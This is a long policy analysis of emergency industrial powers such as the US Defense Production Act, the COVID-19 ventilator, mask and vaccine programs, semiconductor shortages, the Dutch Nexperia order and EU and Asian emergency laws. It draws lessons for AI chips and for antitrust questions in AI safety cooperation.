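Trump made the necessary finding for munitions on 11 June 2026, citing limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and parts that take a long time to make. Rocket motors and guidance systems are among the scarcest parts, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude", as quoted in Roque's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential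 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026).

The munitions finding does not cover AI developers, but a President could make a similar one for them. Sharing compute would be the easier case. Suppose the Department of Defense needed 50,000 chips for an urgent project and no developer could spare more than 20,000. Three developers could agree on how many each would provide and whose commercial work to delay. Without a section 708 agreement, competitors who divided an order this way would take a serious legal risk.

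Safety work is less straightforward because the antitrust problems depend on the kind of cooperation. Two developers can probably compare methods for testing models without restricting competition, but if they agree to delay their next models until both pass a test, they limit what customers can buy.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

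Section 708 could provide something close to the waiver that Amodei wanted, at least for future talks. It would not protect statements that executives made before the government sponsored an agreement. The companies would also have to accept officials at their meetings and a record of what they discussed.

The agreement would still have to serve the national defense. A delay that gave utilities time to fix weaknesses a new model had found could count as protecting critical infrastructure. A general pause would be much harder to justify, especially for an administration that sees a lead over China as a defense goal. But section 708 does not require an agreement to increase production, so a President who considered the next generation of models a direct threat could try to use the section to arrange a pause.

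Any company could refuse to join such a pause, or could join and later leave. The defense would not apply under European or Asian competition law, and Chinese developers would be free to continue.

### Requests without a legal order

The government can also ask for cooperation without compelling it. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted any further work to go through a small team that would coordinate with it. Both companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

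The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The agency may therefore have got part of what it wanted within days, without a court case.

Getting the same result with the DPA would have been difficult. Commerce can order a company to stop doing something, but it has to connect the order to allocating materials, services or facilities. An order to stop studying a branch of mathematics would be hard to justify that way, and an order not to publish the results would raise a serious free speech objection.

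Cryptographers faced such a request in 1981, when a group that included academics and the NSA's top lawyer recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Some did for a while. The arrangement depended on researchers trusting the agency to ask for changes only when it had a good reason.

The White House has also influenced who can use new models. In June 2026, it pushed for limits on the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026). By July, it was deciding which companies could have access, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described work with developers on secret safety measures, while lawmakers complained that the administration's approach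 was "ad-hoc".

Requests can be faster and more flexible than orders, which matters when a new model may create risks that no existing rule describes. They also give outsiders much less to examine. A DPA order has to rest on a legal finding that a company can challenge, but when officials make a request in a private phone call, the public may never learn what they asked for or offered in return.

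A company may also find it hard to refuse an official's request, especially after what happened to Anthropic. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress other people's speech, though they may still try to persuade them. If an official mentions a pending contract or a supply chain label while asking a developer to withhold research, a judge could reasonably treat the request as a threat.

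In October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under national intelligence director Jay Clayton. Creating a task force does not give it power over private companies. To compel AI developers to help, its members will have to work through agencies that already have legal powers or ask Congress for new powers.

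## What the powers achieved during COVID-19

No President has used the DPA to speed up AI on a large scale, so the best recent evidence of how fast the law works comes from the pandemic. Between March 2020 and September 2021, agencies put priority ratings on 73 contracts and orders for medical goods, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The first ratings were for ventilators and masks, and later ones were for vaccines, drugs and tests. The government also spent about $3.1 billion on 60 projects to expand American factories, but only six of these, worth about $200 million, used Title III. The rest had similar goals but relied on other laws and funding.

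| | General Motors ventilators | N95 masks | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the DPA | Presidential order of 27 March 2020 | Rated contracts dating from 26 March 2020 | Ratings for vaccine makers from the summer of 2020 |
| Federal money | $489.4 million | $623.5 million for rated orders and up to $278.7 million for factories, by September 2020 | Nearly $14 billion by December 2020 |
| Early deliveries | First machines in April 2020 | 166.5 million masks on one agency's orders by September 2020 | First doses in December 2020 |
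| Output | 30,000 by 31 August 2020 | US production rose from 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021. | Hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021 |

These results came from priority ratings, cash, promises to buy and faster approvals, and from companies that started work before anyone ordered them to.

### The order to General Motors

In March 2020, health officials expected hospitals to run out of ventilators, the machines that push air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe on their own. General Motors (GM) had never made one, but it had a large network of parts suppliers and an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Ventec Life Systems, a small manufacturer, had a working design. The two companies first talked on 17 and 18 March, according to General Motors (2020).

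Trump signed an order on 27 March directing the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to make GM accept and prioritize federal ventilator contracts. "GM was wasting time," he said in the White House's *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production* (2020). But GM was already within weeks of starting production, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Orders GM to Make Ventilators Under Defense Production Law* (2020).

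HHS announced GM's contract for 30,000 ventilators on 8 April. GM delivered the first machines that month, and some went to a Chicago hospital that was running short. The contract required only 6,132 ventilators by 1 June, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, so most were due well after the first peak of the pandemic. GM delivered the last one on 31 August, about five months after the order.

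The order probably did little to get production started. Michigan Public (2020) reported that GM had indicated it would mass-produce ventilators whether or not the government forced it to. The contract mattered more, because it gave GM a buyer for every machine. The DPA rating also required American suppliers to put GM's parts ahead of unrated orders, which may have saved some time. With the same contract but no DPA, GM would probably have delivered most of the ventilators at roughly the same time.

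Other companies had a similar experience. Michigan Public's *FEMA Hadn't Ordered Ventilators. Manufacturers Forged Ahead Anyway* (2020) describes how manufacturers found partners, ordered parts and retooled factories while the government was still asking for information. The Pentagon had contracts that let it tell some medical manufacturers to increase production in a crisis. It activated its contract with Zoll Medical only on 26 March, when Zoll was already expanding its output 25-fold. The order therefore only redirected ventilators that Zoll had decided to make for other customers.

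An earlier promise to buy ventilators might have achieved more. Zoll's chief executive, Jon Rennert, compared the situation with the Second World War, when aircraft makers knew that the government would buy their planes. HHS gave mask makers a similar assurance in late February 2020, when it announced that it would buy hundreds of millions of masks, but ventilator makers had to wait weeks longer for one.

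A rating could not fix shortages of ventilator parts. General Electric had a rated contract worth $336 million and planned with Ford to make 50,000 simple ventilators by mid-July. The companies had made fewer than half by then because of global parts shortages, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Press Herald. Nobody had made this model in such numbers before, and the companies had to find new suppliers for about a third of its parts. The government extended the deadline to the end of August.

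### A stockpile of unused ventilators

By mid-August 2020, HHS had sent 15,057 ventilators to hospitals and states and had 95,713 in the national stockpile, almost all of them from pandemic contracts. It had distributed only about 14 percent of the total. Joseph White of Reuters reported later that month that the stockpile had grown to 108,000, with 12,000 ventilators at hospitals. These totals do not show how many GM ventilators hospitals used.

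The need for ventilators had fallen while the factories were getting ready. Doctors had learned to treat many patients with gentler forms of breathing support, and the projected share of hospitalized patients who would need a ventilator fell from a third in the spring to less than a quarter by August. States also shared machines and bought their own. Dan Adelman, a professor of operations management at the University of Chicago, said the government had ordered twice as many ventilators as the worst case required.

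Peter Navarro, who coordinated DPA policy in the White House, said it had been better to have too many ventilators than too few. That is a fair defense of the decisions made in March 2020, when a shortage could have killed thousands of people, but a weaker one for contracts signed once the need was falling.

Some of the machines were also unsuitable. The government bought 11,200 ventilators through Combat Medical Systems, a distributor, for about $70 million. They proved inadequate for COVID-19 patients and stayed in warehouses, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for medical equipment managers. The distributor appears on GAO's list of companies with rated contracts, which can give an order priority over others but don't ensure that the buyer has chosen suitable equipment.

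### How mask production grew sixfold

N95 masks filter out most airborne particles. Before the pandemic, American manufacturers met most of the country's demand, which came mainly from construction, mining and other industries. When the pandemic began, they redirected masks to hospitals and then expanded production.

HHS and FEMA placed priority ratings on 12 contracts and orders with five companies, totaling about 889 million N95s and similar masks, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020). The government supported new production lines through separate awards.

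| Company | Date of award | Maximum federal amount | Planned increase in masks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | 15 April 2020 | $27.3 million | 144 million |
| O&M Halyard | 15 April 2020 | $29.3 million | 150 million |
| 3M | 17 April 2020 | $76.0 million | 156 million |
| 3M | 1 May 2020 | $126.0 million | 312 million |
| Moldex-Metric | 8 May 2020 | $20.1 million | 60 million |

GAO's list does not separate Title III awards from similar ones. The five awards total $278.7 million, but the Department of Defense had set aside only about $213 million of its pandemic Title III money for all medical supplies, so at least part of the expansion must have used other funds.

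By May 2021, American factories were making about 281 million N95s a month, 235 million more than in March 2020. Four federal projects accounted for more than 50 million of that increase, a little over a fifth. Most of the rest presumably came from manufacturers' own investments, which GAO also credits. Companies had reason to invest because hospitals wanted far more masks than they could get.

GAO interviewed six companies that received federal money to expand production of medical supplies. Five said the money helped them expand faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it. The sample is small, and companies may be inclined to praise funding they received, but the answers suggest that the money sped up some expansions that would have happened anyway and made others possible. Without any federal projects, mask production would probably still have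 risen several times over, but the shortage would have lasted longer.

The N95 shortage lasted a long time even with the emergency powers. In September 2020, about five months after the first factory awards, FEMA did not expect the supply of medical N95s to catch up with demand until January 2021. American production capacity exceeded estimated demand by May 2021, more than a year after the awards began.

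Companies with rated orders also competed with one another for the same supplies. Masks and ventilators both need meltblown fabric, a filter material made of very fine plastic fibers. One company told GAO that a rated order had helped it get enough fabric to deliver on time. But at one point more than ten companies with rated orders were trying to buy the fabric, and HHS had to help them find other suppliers and ways of making it. The government also paid three companies up to $18.2 million in total to produce more filter material, much less than it spent on finished masks.

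In April 2020, HHS also used the allocation power to make two American companies sell it a shipment of masks they had imported. The Justice Department brought charges under the ban on hoarding, and in one case it seized more than 100,000 face masks and 10,000 surgical gowns. These actions may have discouraged speculators, but the quantities were tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of masks on order.

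### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to develop and produce vaccines, treatments and tests faster. By December, the program had obligated nearly $14 billion for vaccine development and manufacturing, Fortune (2021) reported. The money let companies prepare for large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed its trials, the government would bear much of the loss.

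Much of the time saved came from changes in how companies tested vaccines. Some phases of the clinical trials overlapped with each other and with animal studies, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The program also backed several types of vaccine so one failure would not stop the whole effort. None of these steps needed the DPA, nor did the Food and Drug Administration's decision in December 2020 to authorize the first two vaccines for emergency use without waiting for full approval.

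The DPA helped with the narrower problem of getting enough equipment and materials to make the vaccines. *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed’s mission*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, counted 18 priority ratings since August 2020. Fortune reported that at least 23 vaccine-related contracts used the law. GAO, which covered a longer period, counted 20 ratings for supplies alone, including syringes, vials and manufacturing equipment, and found ratings on six vaccine manufacturing contracts.

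GAO noted that officials also worked with suppliers to increase production of critical materials. Three projects to expand production of vaccine supplies received about $230 million, including $138 million for a company that planned to make 540 million syringes a year.

The manufacturers told GAO that the ratings helped them keep supplies flowing steadily. They benefited from the ratings, so their view does not settle how much difference the ratings made. Bown (2022) reports in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* that Operation Warp Speed produced hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021, but that plants in the European Union and India overtook American production soon afterward. American ratings did not cover those plants, so a country could produce vaccines on a very large scale without such ratings. The ratings may have helped the United States more with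 its early lead than with its eventual output.

The ratings may even have made some shortages worse. Bown, a trade economist, examines whether the price constraints in the 2020 contracts unintentionally worsened them. Suppliers earn no premium on rated orders, so makers of scarce materials may have had less reason to expand. Bown also examines whether companies contributed to the shortages by rushing to open new vaccine plants around the world.

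Without the DPA, the first Americans would probably still have received vaccines in December 2020, because that date depended mostly on trials and authorizations. Vaccine production in the following months might have grown more slowly in the United States and somewhat faster in countries that needed the same materials.

### Customers who had to wait

Rated orders for vaccines could delay other medicines. In the best-known case, they interrupted a contract manufacturer's production of Tepezza, Horizon Therapeutics' drug for thyroid eye disease. Contract manufacturers make drugs for several companies in the same plant, so using a production line for vaccines may delay another company's product. A priority rating does not require the government to compensate the drug's owner or the patients who need it.

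One vaccine manufacturer warned GAO that ratings could also limit supplies for other lifesaving products, such as the seasonal flu vaccine. Agencies met to discuss how ratings could affect users outside medicine as well. Hospitals, water treatment plants and rocket launch sites all needed liquid oxygen, and makers of syringes and fire hoses both needed resin, which was scarce after hurricanes and ice storms in Texas and Louisiana. HHS began using a template to assess the effects on other users before it issued a rating.

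Vaccine makers abroad complained that they were losing inputs from American suppliers. *The WTO and vaccine supply chain resilience during a pandemic* describes how cross-border supply chains can worsen such shortages and hold back vaccine production. A factory may have to stop for lack of a single filter or bag. If a rating sends that part to an American plant that already has enough, the foreign plant loses output with no gain at the American one. If both plants would have stopped without the part, the rating mainly changes which country gets the vaccine.

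Nobody knows the total amount of displacement. GAO's June 2025 review, *Defense Production Act*, reports that agencies can usually track the ratings they issue but cannot see whether a company delayed unrated orders to fill the rated ones. A company may tell its customers about a delay without telling the government. The cases that became public are therefore likely to be those where a company had a strong reason to complain.

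### Pandemic money for defense companies

In March 2020, the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law, gave the Department of Defense $1 billion for DPA purchases. The department planned to spend about $213 million of it on medical supplies and $687 million on defense suppliers in financial trouble, mainly in aviation, space, shipbuilding and microelectronics. It set aside the remaining $100 million to support loans.

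According to GAO's 2025 count, the department's Title III investments included about $730 million for defense suppliers facing hardship because of the pandemic and $208 million for health resources. The defense suppliers received about three and a half times as much as medical ones.

The department's inspector general reviewed six awards worth $207 million and found that officials had followed the rules, according to Nextgov's *DOD oversight report tracks pandemic spending* (2021). The department's priorities are more debatable. The awards had a real defense rationale, since replacing the only maker of an aircraft part could take years if it went bankrupt. But in September 2020, FEMA still had unfilled requests for 15.8 million surgical masks, 8.8 million gowns and 149.3 million nitrile gloves. More money would not have filled those requests at once, since factories take time to expand and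 HHS had other funds for medical supplies, but it might have helped later shortages end sooner.

Lending was even slower. In May 2020, Trump authorized the US International Development Finance Corporation to make DPA loans. The only loan from fiscal 2018 to 2024, $410 million to expand production of vaccines and critical medicines, came in 2023. As of 2025, agencies had acted on three of GAO's four recommendations from 2020 and 2021, but not on its recommendation that the corporation evaluate whether its loan program worked.

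The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 provided another $10 billion for medical uses of the DPA, but by then the worst mask shortages were ending. Some 2021 projects were meant to prepare for the next pandemic. Between May and September, agencies backed ten projects to make nitrile gloves and their raw materials in the United States, with full production expected by September 2024. Such factories need customers after the emergency ends. One company that had received Title III money to make swabs for COVID-19 tests closed a plant in late 2023 because demand had collapsed.

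### An untrained workforce and missing records

In *From Shortages to Stockpiles*, James Baker (2020), the former military appeals judge, argued that the government had been too cautious with the DPA, which it was slow to use and then used only episodically. The White House coronavirus task force had deliberately favored a tailored approach to limit disruption to private companies. That kept displacement down, but it also left agencies still negotiating many contracts when hospitals already needed the supplies.

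HHS and FEMA also had few people who knew how to use the DPA. Only three of HHS's 20 contracting officers had worked with priority ratings before. FEMA's DPA office had four full-time employees, and many of the 26 people sent to help them needed training. HHS relied on the Department of Defense to manage factory awards, but at first the two departments had trouble transferring the money between them.

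In 2019, a large pandemic exercise showed that officials did not understand how they could use the DPA to relieve medical shortages. HHS had not carried out the exercise's recommendations on this before COVID-19 arrived. It had also not put ratings on medical contracts in advance, although GAO had suggested in 2008 that agencies consider doing so. HHS explained that it had been able to buy what it needed commercially.

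FEMA started work on a voluntary agreement with medical companies in April 2020, established it in August and held the first meeting to carry it out in October. Officials and industry representatives told GAO that the delay had kept the agreement from having a meaningful effect, and that the agreement duplicated other efforts. Mandatory waiting periods in the DPA caused part of the delay, so FEMA later asked Congress to make them more flexible in an emergency.

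The government also kept poor records of which contracts had ratings. Of the 25 rated contracts for medical supplies that GAO identified by September 2020, only four were marked as rated in the government's main procurement database. Without better records, nobody could compare delivery times for rated and ordinary contracts. In 2021, the White House budget office set up a web page to collect this information for pandemic contracts. But even a complete list would not show what would have happened without the ratings, or which unrated customers had to wait.

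### Lessons for AI chips

Like ventilators, AI chips are existing products, so an agency can order a specific model instead of paying for uncertain research. Only a few companies make the important parts of either product, so officials would know which ones to contact. HHS bought most of its ventilators through nine rated contracts, and a chip program might not need more contracts than that.

When there are few suppliers, several rated buyers may also want the same scarce part. High-bandwidth memory could become a bottleneck for a chip program, as meltblown fabric was for masks. If ten companies all had ratings for AI servers, officials would still have to decide who got the memory or help the buyers find more. Finding another source would be much harder than it was for fabric.

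The largest difference between mobilizing for COVID-19 and for AI is in the factories. A mask maker could raise output by adding machines to an existing building, and GM went from a first phone call to finished ventilators in about a month, but no carmaker could convert a plant to make advanced AI chips. The mask and ventilator programs are better guides to making simpler equipment, such as server racks or some electrical transformer parts.

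The government was also the main buyer of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Its promise to buy them created a market before anyone knew whether they would work. AI chips already have a huge private market, so a similar promise would add little during a boom.

Chips do not need anything like a clinical trial or a drug authorization before they go on sale, so the regulatory changes that saved so much time for vaccines have no direct equivalent for AI. The closest comparison is permits for data centers and power plants, over which the DPA gives officials far less certain authority.

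A mistaken order for AI chips could be expensive in a different way from one for ventilators. Unused ventilators can be stored until the next emergency if someone maintains them, but unused chips would soon be out of date.

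## Semiconductor shortages and the emergency powers of other governments

The pandemic caused a shortage of chips as well as masks. The US government responded to the chip shortage with persuasion and a threat to demand data, rather than using priority ratings to decide which industries got chips. Other governments have their own emergency laws, some of which cover factories that an American rating cannot reach, such as the South Korean plants that make most of the memory for AI chips.

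### Why cars ran out of chips

In spring 2020, carmakers closed their factories and canceled chip orders. Chipmakers sold the capacity to companies that made laptops, game consoles and network equipment, which people stuck at home were buying in large numbers. When car sales recovered later that year, carmakers had to wait behind these other customers. Disruptions at plants then cut the supply of chips. In early 2021, a winter storm shut chip plants in Texas, and a fire damaged a Japanese plant owned by Renesas, a major supplier to the car industry. That summer, COVID-19 outbreaks closed packaging plants in Malaysia.

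Most of the scarce chips were old designs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) lists shortages of microcontrollers, which control simple parts such as window motors, and of chips for power management and sensors. Chipmakers measure manufacturing processes in nanometers, and smaller numbers generally mean newer processes. The scarce microcontrollers used processes of 40 to 250 nanometers, while leading AI chips use 5 nanometers or less.

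A car can contain more than a thousand chips, and one missing chip worth a dollar can keep it from leaving the factory. In September 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cut carmakers' production by 7.7 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion that year.

Chipmakers had almost no spare capacity to fill the gap. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that chip factories ran at over 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, which is very high for plants that need regular maintenance. Few companies wanted to build new factories for older types of chips that earned little.

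### Why carmakers did not get priority

Carmakers' trade groups pressed the Biden administration to help them get chips. In May 2021, a coalition that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Intel told Congress that the government should not intervene while industry corrected the imbalance between supply and demand. Some of these companies were competing with carmakers for factory capacity, so they had an interest in keeping the government out.

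The administration did not use ratings to move carmakers ahead. The U.S. Department of Commerce considered the private sector "best positioned to address the near-term challenge", and officials helped companies share information and form partnerships.

A good argument for caution was that a rating would not have produced more chips, and makers of medical devices and broadband equipment needed the same kinds as carmakers. If a company that makes heart monitors had five days of chips in stock and a rating for carmakers cut its deliveries by a tenth, its stock would run out after about 50 days. The rating might have saved jobs at car plants but delayed equipment for hospitals.

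But the existing queue favored buyers who had ordered early or could pay more, so it did not put hospitals first either. Officials could in principle have put medical devices ahead of cars, and cars ahead of game consoles, but they needed to know which factories made which chips and who else was buying them. In early 2021, they mostly did not have that information.

The DPA was also a poor fit because family cars are hard to bring under its definition of national defense, and many of the chip factories were in Taiwan, Japan and Europe, where American ratings have no legal force. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in May 2021 that she was trying to get TSMC to prioritize American carmakers. Taiwan's economy ministry had already raised the problem with local chipmakers that January, after appeals from several governments.

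TSMC said it would make 60 percent more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020. The requests may therefore have achieved more than priority ratings on American factories would have, although TSMC also had customers eager to pay for those chips.

### The 2021 request for data

In September 2021, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers, their customers and the companies between them for information about inventories, demand and deliveries. Replies were voluntary (ITPro, *US companies have less than a five-day supply of semiconductors*), but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would compel companies to respond if they did not cooperate. Section 705 of the DPA gave the government that power.

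The request alarmed TSMC and the South Korean memory makers, because a chipmaker's customer list and stock levels are valuable secrets. A buyer who knows that a supplier has full warehouses can demand a lower price. TSMC replied by the November deadline but said it had left out information about specific customers.

The department received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker. The threat probably helped, though many companies short of chips had their own reasons to answer. In January 2022, officials were still pursuing companies that had not replied or had given less complete answers than their competitors.

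The best-known finding was that the median stock of the chips buyers found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. The finding did not cover all chips at all American companies, although ITPro's headline makes it sound as if it did. It was still alarming, because an outbreak that closed a foreign chip plant for two or three weeks could stop an American factory that had only a few days of stock.

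The survey also found that the main bottleneck was a lack of capacity at chip factories. Priority ratings on orders could not quickly add capacity. The department used the results to argue for $52 billion for the domestic chip industry, which Congress approved in the CHIPS Act in July 2022.

The findings came out four months after the request, when the shortage was more than a year old. Officials who wanted to divide AI chips among users would need similar data every quarter, and in more detail than TSMC was willing to give.

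### How the shortage ended

The shortage eased mainly because demand for consumer electronics fell. People who had bought a laptop or a television during the pandemic did not need another one in 2022, and inflation left them with less to spend. Chipmakers then had capacity for other customers, and car production recovered during 2023.

New equipment helped too. The chip industry had never invested more than $115 billion in a year before 2021, but the U.S. Department of Commerce cited a forecast of nearly $150 billion for that year and more for 2022. Most of this spending began before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, and the large American factories that the law supported came too late to help. TSMC's first plant in Arizona, for example, began volume production in late 2024, and it makes advanced processors rather than the older types of chips that carmakers had lacked.

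By early 2023, memory makers had more chips than they could sell, and prices were falling sharply. A government that had promised in 2021 to buy the output of a new memory factory might have had to honor that promise during a glut.

### The Dutch order at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech owns it. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. No minister had invoked the law since it came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

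The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply. Because ordinary production could continue and Wingtech remained the owner, the order was closer to a freeze than to a requisition.

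The government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. There was no chip shortage at the time, but the minister feared Europe would lose factories and knowledge it might need in a later emergency. *Government intervention*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes his concern as a threat to "national economic security", which is a broad reason for using a law about the supply of goods.

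At almost the same time, some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for corporate disputes. The court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee. The Dutch government says it had no part in those decisions, but either way, Wingtech lost control of the company within days.

### China's export block

In early October 2025, China barred Nexperia's Chinese sites from exporting their products. About 70 percent of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the ban cut Europe off from chips made in European factories.

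The shortage affected carmakers within weeks. Honda stopped work at a plant in Mexico and reduced production in the United States and Canada, and European manufacturers searched for substitutes. Many of the parts cost only a few cents, but carmakers have to test a replacement before using it.

The Netherlands had acted to protect Europe's supply, but the immediate result was a shortage. How much China was responding to the Dutch order is unclear. The day before Karremans signed it, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses on its blacklist, and Wingtech was on that list. China may have been retaliating against both governments and against the court that removed a Chinese chief executive.

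A trade deal between the United States and China, to which the Netherlands was not a party, allowed exports to resume. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, because China had taken steps to restore supplies.

### Lawsuits in two countries

Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia after the suspension, because the Dutch court's measures stayed in force. By September 2026, Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.12 billion) from Nexperia and others in a Chinese court. China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech accuses them of carrying out, or helping to enforce, "discriminatory restrictive measures" that the Dutch imposed.

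Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reported that the court froze assets worth about 2.14 billion yuan, roughly a quarter of the claim, and also froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

On 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech and Nexperia's Chinese unit to stop interfering with the company's normal business, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Penalties for disobeying can reach 300 million euros. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

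The Dutch court's appointees are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* (2026). Karremans's order was limited to one year, so it has presumably expired unless the government replaced it.

An American chipmaker could face the same kind of lawsuit, and a Chinese court would have no duty to apply the protection that section 707 of the DPA gives suppliers. Micron packages memory in Xi'an, China, and SK Hynix and Samsung both have large memory plants in the country. If the companies' home governments made them divert chips from Chinese buyers, China could block exports from those plants or let the buyers claim against the plants.

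A rating that delays some orders is much less provocative than taking control of a company from its Chinese owner, so China might not respond. It would probably care more about which customers the order affected than about the order's legal form.

In July 2026, the Dutch government was preparing a stronger law for wartime that would let it requisition the stocks of a small number of companies and force them to produce equipment for the armed forces, according to NL Times' *New law will let Dutch gov’t force companies to produce for defense* (2026). The government says it would ask for voluntary help first and has already agreed on compensation with the companies. It will not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include a chipmaker.

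### Priority orders under the European Chips Act

The European Union adopted its Chips Act in September 2023, after the car industry's shortage had largely passed. The law lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, issue its own version of a rated order.

| | US priority ratings | EU priority-rated orders |
|---|---|---|
| When officials can use them | At any time, for an approved defense program | Only during a declared semiconductor crisis |
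| Who has to accept | Most suppliers in the United States | Factories with a special EU status, and companies that agreed to this in return for public money |
| Who benefits | Mainly defense agencies and their contractors | Critical sectors, such as health and energy, and their suppliers |
| Price | No higher than for a comparable unrated order | "Fair and reasonable" |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison | 1.5 percent of daily turnover for each working day of delay |

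The Commission first has to show that serious disruption has caused significant shortages. The shortages must also keep critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products, with serious effects on society, the economy and security. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then votes by qualified majority on whether to declare a crisis. A declaration lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.

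Even then, a priority order is a last resort. The Commission has to consult a board of member states and hear the company's views. It may not issue the order if the factory lacks the capacity or technology to fill it, or if the order would cause the company particular hardship. A customer can benefit only if it tried to protect itself against the shortage and failed, so a hospital supplier that kept no spare chips might get no help.

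The EU penalty is heavier than the American fine, but the EU law has no prison sentence. A chipmaker with annual sales of 1 billion euros could owe about 41,000 euros for each working day it refused to comply.

The act also guards against other countries' emergency powers. If a chip company established in the EU receives a priority order from a foreign government, it must tell the Commission. During a crisis, the Commission can issue its own order if the foreign one would seriously affect critical sectors in Europe. A company with too few chips to fill both orders might have to disobey either the Commission or the foreign government.

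The EU did not declare a crisis under its Chips Act over Nexperia in 2025. Priority orders would probably have done little, because the missing chips were in China and the European factories covered by the act could not quickly replace them.

### The revision proposed in June 2026

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) would replace the 2023 law but keep the same test for declaring a crisis. Its main change to the emergency powers would let the Commission demand information from companies when it saw a risk of serious disruption, without waiting for a crisis. Companies that joined a new platform for sharing supply chain data would not have to answer individual requests.

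European companies would also have to give the Commission any chip data they provided at a foreign government's request. If the United States repeated its voluntary 2021 survey, the Commission would get a copy of their answers, which might make some companies more reluctant to reply.

In its proposal, the European Commission acknowledges that the EU could do little about AI chips. By the Commission's figures, the EU accounts for less than 10 percent of world semiconductor production and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips. European factories could not fill orders for chips they are unable to make. The Commission wants a European plant for advanced chips but does not expect even pilot production before 2030.

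The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, a separate law that has applied since May 2026, lets the Commission ask companies to prioritize other goods in an emergency, though they can decline. It leaves semiconductors to the Chips Act, but it might cover servers or transformers if a shortage disrupted the whole European market.

### Powers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

The three Asian governments have more of what AI needs within their reach. Their most relevant laws cover shortages in general, and the best-known uses of those laws were for masks.

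| Government | Power | Previous use | What it might do for AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | The Foreign Trade Act lets officials restrict exports for security reasons or during a shortage. | In September 2025, officials announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, then suspended them two days later. | Delay exports of AI processors to particular countries |
| South Korea | The Price Stabilization Act lets ministers direct the production, shipment and export of scarce goods for up to five months. | In 2020, mask makers had to sell most of their output through public channels. | Reserve memory for Korean manufacturers |
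| Japan | A 1973 law on emergency supplies lets ministers direct the production and sale of important goods. | In 2020, the government made manufacturers sell it masks for the island of Hokkaido. | Direct memory from plants in Japan to essential users |

South Korea's power is probably the most important for AI, because it covers SK Hynix and Samsung. A 2022 law on strategic industries, which include semiconductors, allows similar emergency measures. But these laws are meant to protect domestic supplies. Chips make up about a quarter of South Korea's exports, so forcing its memory makers to turn away foreign customers would hurt the country's economy.

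Japan also uses subsidy contracts. It has helped pay for TSMC's plant in Kumamoto and Micron's memory plant in Hiroshima, and in return it expects companies to keep producing for at least ten years and to raise output when chips are scarce. A company that accepted those terms would find it hard to object later, though the promise to raise output is worth less when the factory is already running at full capacity.

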